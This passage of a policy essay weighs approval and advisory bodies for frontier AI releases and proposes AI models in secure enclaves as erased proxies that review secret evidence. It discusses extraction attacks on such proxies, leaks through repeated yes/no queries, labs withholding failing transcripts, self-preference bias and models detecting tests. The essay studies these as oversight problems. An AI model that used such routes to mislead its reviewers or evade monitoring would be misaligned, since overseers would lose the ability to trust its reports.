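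The Dutch board's technical knowledge helped it notice a missing risk, while the British intelligence committee struggled to get staff from a department it was investigating. An AI body needs its own experts and a budget that neither a lab nor an agency under review can cut. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body with a board of independent technical experts. He based the idea on Finra, which regulates American brokerage firms under a federal agency's authority. Industry can fund such a body without controlling it if the law sets the fee and every lab has to pay it whatever the reviewers find.

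The surveillance court often got the government to change an application because the government needed its approval. An AI body would have similar leverage if it could delay a release. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This would protect labs from endless reviews, but it would also reward a lab for sending its documents late. The review period should therefore start only when the reviewers have everything they asked for. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw conclusions against a company that refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

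The bird flu board published its minority's reasons, while most closed British judgments stay secret indefinitely. An AI body should let members publish dissents after a security check by someone other than the lab, and should set a date for reconsidering what it has withheld. Some of that material may become safe to publish, since many software flaws stop being dangerous once fixed, but a method for making a pathogen may never be safe. The body should write down even the reasons it keeps secret. Deeks argues that having to give reasons constrains officials and improves their decisions.

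### The case for an advisory body

A body with no power to stop a release would be a less attractive target for capture and could do less damage if someone captured it. It might also be quicker to set up. Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier made a related argument in *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026), where they wrote that the US administration lacked the authority to require vetting of frontier models but could use existing agencies to run a voluntary version.

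Leicht would place outside evaluators inside the labs permanently and have them report to the government, which would make any decisions. He thinks officials lack the skill to do this work and that government staff in a company's offices would be too intrusive. Evaluators who don't belong to a department could also keep working no matter which department ends up in charge of AI policy. His plan relies heavily on whoever holds power, since the White House could ignore a serious problem that the evaluators found.

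*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal by a former Google DeepMind employee, is meant to make reviewers' advice harder to ignore. It concerns the sale of AI for uses such as weapons targeting and surveillance, but the design would also suit model releases. Seven reviewers would examine risky contracts before the company signed them. They could not block a contract, but if they found that it broke the company's standards, the company's leaders would have to fix the problem or explain in writing why they were going ahead. An annual report to the company's AI staff would include the number of times leaders had overruled the reviewers.

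Only two or three of the seven members would have security clearances, so most would not depend on the government for permission to do their work. The company would have to give staff 30 days' notice of any change to the reviewers' mandate and disclose any unresolved findings. These rules would make it harder for the company to abolish the reviewers quietly. But the report would go to employees, so the public would learn about an overruled warning only if the company or somebody inside it chose to make the warning public.

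Advice has had mixed results elsewhere. The bird flu board had no veto, yet journals and officials waited for its recommendation. Senator Rockefeller's handwritten objection to the NSA's surveillance had no visible effect for more than two years. This was partly because hardly anyone knew about the letter, whereas people knew the board was considering the papers. An advisory body for AI would therefore need the right to tell the public that it had advised against a release, even if it could not say why.

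### The case for no such body

Some critics oppose any requirement for official approval. The James Madison Institute objected in May that the review then under discussion would in effect require the government to sign off on a model before release, and would be more intrusive than the Biden-era policy the administration had abandoned. A related worry is political favouritism, because officials could punish a company by refusing to approve its models. Judicial review would reduce this danger but not remove it, since a company that wins its case after six months may already have lost its customers to a competitor.

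It may also be too early for such a body. The Semafor column that defended some secrecy also argued that safety evaluations depend on knowledge from past mistakes, and that air travel became safe only after decades of regulation and research. Cole Salvador, who supports seriously considering approval rules, wrote in *Certified Safe* (2024) that significant work had to come first. A body with poor tests might stop harmless models and approve dangerous ones.

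An approval could even make people less careful. In the worked example, a reviewer with a 50% chance of capture still reduced the chance that an approved system was unsafe from 20% to 13.6%. But labs might relax their own checks because they expected the reviewer to catch any problems. If that raised the share of unsafe submissions from 20% to a little over 28%, the chance that an approved system was unsafe would return to 20%, and the official approval would encourage the public to ignore the danger.

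Liability for harm, published test results and requirements to report incidents would avoid some of these problems. These measures work best when harm is limited and people can learn from it. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created its aviation regulator after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and they argue that waiting for a comparable AI disaster may be too late. But they concede that ordinary rule-making may be too slow to keep up with AI, which is a problem for any regulator created in advance.

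Without a go/no-go body, the public still would not make the decision. In June 2026, no US law required approval for a frontier model, yet the Commerce Department had two taken off the market within 90 minutes. The department had no duty to hear an advocate, publish a gist or record a dissent.

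## AI systems as the proxy

People cannot unlearn a secret. A special advocate who has read closed material still knows it when the case ends, and an assessor who has read a lab's attack transcript may later work for a competitor. Secret-holders therefore let few people read the material and restrict whom those readers may talk to.

Some researchers propose using an AI system instead of a human proxy. It would read the secret material inside a sealed computer and answer questions that both sides had agreed on. The operators would then erase the AI system, so that only the answers left the computer.

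### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) set out a general theory of this kind of arrangement in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They use "structured transparency" for systems that enforce a prior decision about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

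Three obstacles to sharing information affect human proxies. The "copy problem" is that someone who shares information loses control over how the recipient uses it. This is why courts bar most contact between an advocate who has read the file and the excluded party. The "bundling problem" is that one fact is hard to share without others. A driving licence proves a customer's age but also shows her address, and a gist of the secret evidence may expose the informant along with the allegation. The "recursive oversight problem" is that an overseer who sees everything could also misuse it, so somebody has to oversee the overseer.

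They divide the solution into five parts. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the transcript of the power grid attack shows a model working without human help. Input privacy means the computer can process the transcript without the regulator reading it. Output privacy means nobody can work out the method of attack from the answer. Input verification establishes that the transcript is genuine, and output verification establishes that the agreed process produced the answer. "Flow governance" ensures that neither the lab nor the regulator can change the rules alone.

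### From agreed model to erased copy

Google researchers Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a capable AI model could act as the trusted third party. Cryptographers can already compare two people's wealth without revealing either figure, but their methods become impractical for open-ended questions about documents. In one of the researchers' examples, a regulator wants to check whether a company stores customers' data safely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. They agree on a model and a prompt. The model then examines the company's code and database, and the system can output only "YES" or "NO".

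Both sides need a model that they trust to be capable and impartial. This is easiest if its weights are public, because anyone can then examine and test it. But public weights also help a dishonest lab, which could keep rewording its files and testing them on its own copy until the model gave the answer the lab wanted.

Both sides also need proof that the agreed model is the one that ran. The sealed computer is usually a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does, and signs it with a key derived from those numbers. Each side checks the fingerprint before sending any data. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype that extends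 the signed record to the model's weights, prompt, input and output. A judge could use such a record to confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular file.

The proof covers only what the chip measures. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in an AI service that runs in enclaves. WhatsApp's system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at its parent company, Meta, could have used them to run harmful code without changing the fingerprint.

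A clever questioner can get a model to reveal what it has read, so something other than the model itself has to restrict the output. Duddu and He tested three small open models on documents with certain details marked as secret. Without defences, queries designed to extract the secrets succeeded 49–100% of the time. Extra training, plus a second model that checked and rewrote answers, cut this to 1–4%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the same type of model both removed reworded leaks and judged whether any remained. Even 1% would be too high for an informant's name, which is a reason to allow only fixed answers such as "YES" and "NO".

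Shumailov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves on leading AI chips did not guarantee that memory would be erased, so operators would also have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again. Defence contractors already sell a simpler version of this kind of system. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, reports that US defence and intelligence staff use commercial models that search isolated classified libraries, and that operators often set these systems to delete questions and answers after each session. Because the users have clearance, these systems do not have to limit what their answers would reveal to outsiders.

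### Trials of secure enclaves

The main trials so far have used enclaves to test AI models, with people interpreting the results. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined ran a pilot with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and writing and approving the test took the rest.

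*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ties a published test score to the exact model, test code and data that produced it. Users can check that the model answering their questions is the one that was tested. The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an enclave on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while a graphics chip without an enclave produced 202 per second at 12 cents per 100,000. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on graphics chips to remove most of this difference in speed and cost.

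A later pilot used such a chip with real secrets. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions. Singapore's AI safety institute used prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses.

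*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), reports that some of Gemini's code was not inspected. Its method let each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts used only approved functions that could not send data out. Rewriting Gemini's code to fit this method would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted the gap. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the proof of what had run. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud provider, so a lab under review by a regulator should not hold all three roles.

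Others are developing similar arrangements. The company Tinfoil (2026) describes "verifiable clean rooms" for auditors and labs, and the US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' assets. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) comes closer to an AI proxy, because in its design the model helps judge applications for public grants.

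### AI agents that bargain over a secret

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using enclaves to address a problem inventors face. An investor will not pay for an idea without seeing it, but has little reason to pay after seeing it. The inventor and the investor therefore each send an AI agent into an enclave, where the inventor's agent can reveal everything. If the agents agree on a price, the system releases the invention and the payment. Otherwise, it deletes the conversation.

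Enclaves sometimes fail, so the proposal includes splitting the secret among several providers, of which *k* would have to collude to steal it. Let *p* be the chance of detecting each provider's breach, and *C* the penalty each provider pays if the theft comes to light. The providers then have no incentive to steal a secret worth up to:

*V* = *k* × *C* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] / (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 50% and *C* is $10 million, a secret worth up to $10 million is safe with one provider. If three providers would have to collude, the limit rises to $210 million.

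The formula is less reassuring for hazardous information because it compares the penalty with what the secret is worth to the thief, not with the harm to everyone else. A method for making a pathogen might have little market value and still kill many people, and a hostile government that wanted the method might not care about the penalty.

### How much an answer reveals

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to choose between two possibilities. Each further answer doubles the number of possibilities a questioner can tell apart, so 20 answers can single out one of 2^20, or 1,048,576. Someone who knew that an informant was one of a million people could find him by asking 20 times whether he was in the first half of the remaining list.

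The man accused of attending a meeting on 14 March would need only nine yes-or-no answers to find the date the government wanted to keep from him, because nine such answers can distinguish 512 possibilities and a year has at most 366 days.

Small changes to the answer format can affect how much information the answers reveal. If the system can also decline to answer, each question has three outcomes, and 20 questions can distinguish about 3.5 billion possibilities. Response time can also reveal something about the answer, so Duddu and He made every response take equally long. A written gist of 100 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 could carry about 1,300 bits. Grammar reduces the real figure, but a gist would still usually carry much more information than 20 yes/no answers.

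The number of bits disclosed is a poor measure of harm. A long gist may be harmless, but a single "yes" to "Is his brother the informant?" could get someone killed. A "yes" to "Does the attack work over the internet?" could tell a hacker which approach to pursue. Somebody therefore has to vet the questions as well as limit their number.

Erasure makes the limit harder to enforce. If a thousand outsiders each ask a fresh copy one question, each copy reveals at most one bit, but together the outsiders could learn a thousand bits. The copies cannot keep count because each has no record of the others. A separate system has to record every question and block further answers when the total gets too high.

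### Instructing a fresh copy

Erasing what an AI advocate has read could ease the bar on contact. The man's lawyers could brief a copy of the AI that had read nothing, then let it read the file and answer. They could then talk freely about what to try next with another new copy, which could not give the secret away because it would not know it.

His lawyers could also give a copy of the AI system his diary, medical records and phone bills for the whole year and ask it to look for conflicts with the secret file. It could find the hospital stay without anyone telling him which evening mattered, then explain the conflict in full to the judge, who is allowed to read the file. A special advocate could make the same comparison, but might not have time to go through a year of records each time the lawyers found more.

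A copy that has read the file faces the same difficulty as a human advocate, because its questions can reveal as much as its answers. If only the man knows the innocent explanation, the copy cannot safely ask him for it.

Outsiders with technical knowledge may benefit more. The water engineer in the earlier example could ask a copy her question about unstaffed plants directly, and the copy could search the file and answer "no". She would not need a clearance or a confidentiality agreement.

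### What the secret-holder leaves out

An enclave can prove which transcripts the proxy model read, but not that the lab supplied them all. Suppose a lab's model attacked a copy of an industrial controller 20 times and succeeded three times. If the lab hands over only the transcripts of the 17 failures, even an honest and capable proxy will report that the attack did not work.

The law could require the lab to record a fingerprint of each test as it runs, so that a missing transcript would leave a visible gap. Duddu and He's prototype makes a similar record of each input. But the lab could still run a test on a machine that kept no record.

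People sometimes notice omissions because they know something from outside the file, as Rachel Toney did when she used papers from an earlier case. An AI proxy erased after that case could not have done this.

A sealed archive of past cases would give new copies some of this knowledge, but it would also put many secrets in one place. Intelligence agencies already worry about this. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window".

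### Who controls the model

An AI proxy has no career to protect and does not need to be invited back, so it can't be captured in some of the usual ways. But whoever trains, prompts or supplies the model could still capture it. For example, a developer could train it to treat certain evidence leniently, and every copy would then have the same bias.

The prompt can have a similar effect without any change to the model. In another example from Shumailov and colleagues, a model analyzes recordings of a rented business property and outputs "YES" only if the space is "severely damaged". A landlord and a tenant may disagree about what counts as severe, and whoever chooses that word settles many disputes in advance. A lab that helped write the questions for its own review would have the same advantage.

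Choosing who supplies the model may be the hardest problem, because the companies that make the most capable models are the ones that most need checking. A lab's model might review the lab or one of its competitors. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own writing above other text that people considered equally good. This preference tended to be stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. The models it tested are now old, but the finding matters if a lab's model helps write a safety report that it later reviews.

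To avoid this sort of bias, Duddu and He used a checking model from a different company than the models it supervised. A regulator could go further by using models from several suppliers and sending any disagreement to a person. This would help less if the models had learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

A model is easier to test for capture than a person is. A regulator could run the model on thousands of old or invented files with known faults, then use the model's fingerprint to confirm that the same model read the secret file. Human reviewers cannot offer this assurance, since a reviewer who did well in a test may be tired or under pressure a month later. But the results would mean less if the model could detect that it was being tested.

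### How reliable the answers are

Shumailov and colleagues did not think models were good enough for their proposal when they made it. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a puzzle in which no two connected points may have the same colour. The model was right only 35% of the time and identified 14% of the correct solutions.

Models have improved greatly since then, but judging a lab's safety evidence is much harder than checking a puzzle, and even small error rates add up over a review. A proxy that is right 97% of the time has only a 54% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake, if its errors are independent. The enclave could run three copies on each question and release only the majority answer, which would still reveal at most one bit per question. If the copies' errors were also independent of each other, the chance of answering all 20 correctly would rise to about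 95%. In practice, copies of one model often make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller.

Models are also poor judges of whether they are in a safe place to talk. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to act for an inventor in a simulated negotiation like those in *NDAI Agreements*. Telling the models they were in an enclave, when there was none, raised their average disclosure from 0.30 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. All ten disclosed less when a simulated security check failed, but three also disclosed less when it passed, with GPT-4o's disclosure falling by about 71%. The other seven disclosed more when it passed. Ordinary software or the people involved should therefore check the proof, rather than leaving the model to decide whether it is safe to speak.

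### Whether it could represent the public

An AI proxy might represent an excluded party better than a special advocate in one respect. A special advocate is not responsible to the party, but the party and his lawyers could choose the AI model, subject to the government's agreement, and write its instructions.

The public cannot give instructions so easily. Legislators could choose the questions on its behalf, and a model could check whether the evidence answers them. But the model would have no mandate to decide how much risk people should accept in return for a better medical system or a stronger economy. Voters could not remove it, and once it was erased, nobody could question it about what it had read.

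Agreed questions also limit the proxy to problems that somebody has already thought of. If the questions all concern cyberattacks and the file shows that the lab misled its own safety staff, a proxy that can answer only "YES" or "NO" cannot report it. One remedy is to always end by asking whether the file contains a serious problem that the other questions missed. If the proxy answered "YES", a cleared person would examine the file.

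Few people could check the enclave's proof for themselves. Participants in the 2024 pilot wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. An icon would make the check easier, but the public would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the experts who designed the icon.

These are good reasons to pair the AI with a human advocate. Suppose a lab hands over 50,000 transcripts. Copies of the model could read them all and flag the worrying ones. The advocate would read those and a random tenth of the rest, argue against release, and answer publicly for her conduct. If the model had wrongly cleared 20 dangerous transcripts, her sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one.

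The drawback is that a person would again know part of the secret, so she would need some restrictions on whom she talked to. Outsiders could still question fresh copies of the model. She might also start to trust the model too much and skim the transcripts it had cleared. The regulator could check for this by occasionally hiding a transcript with a known problem in her sample.
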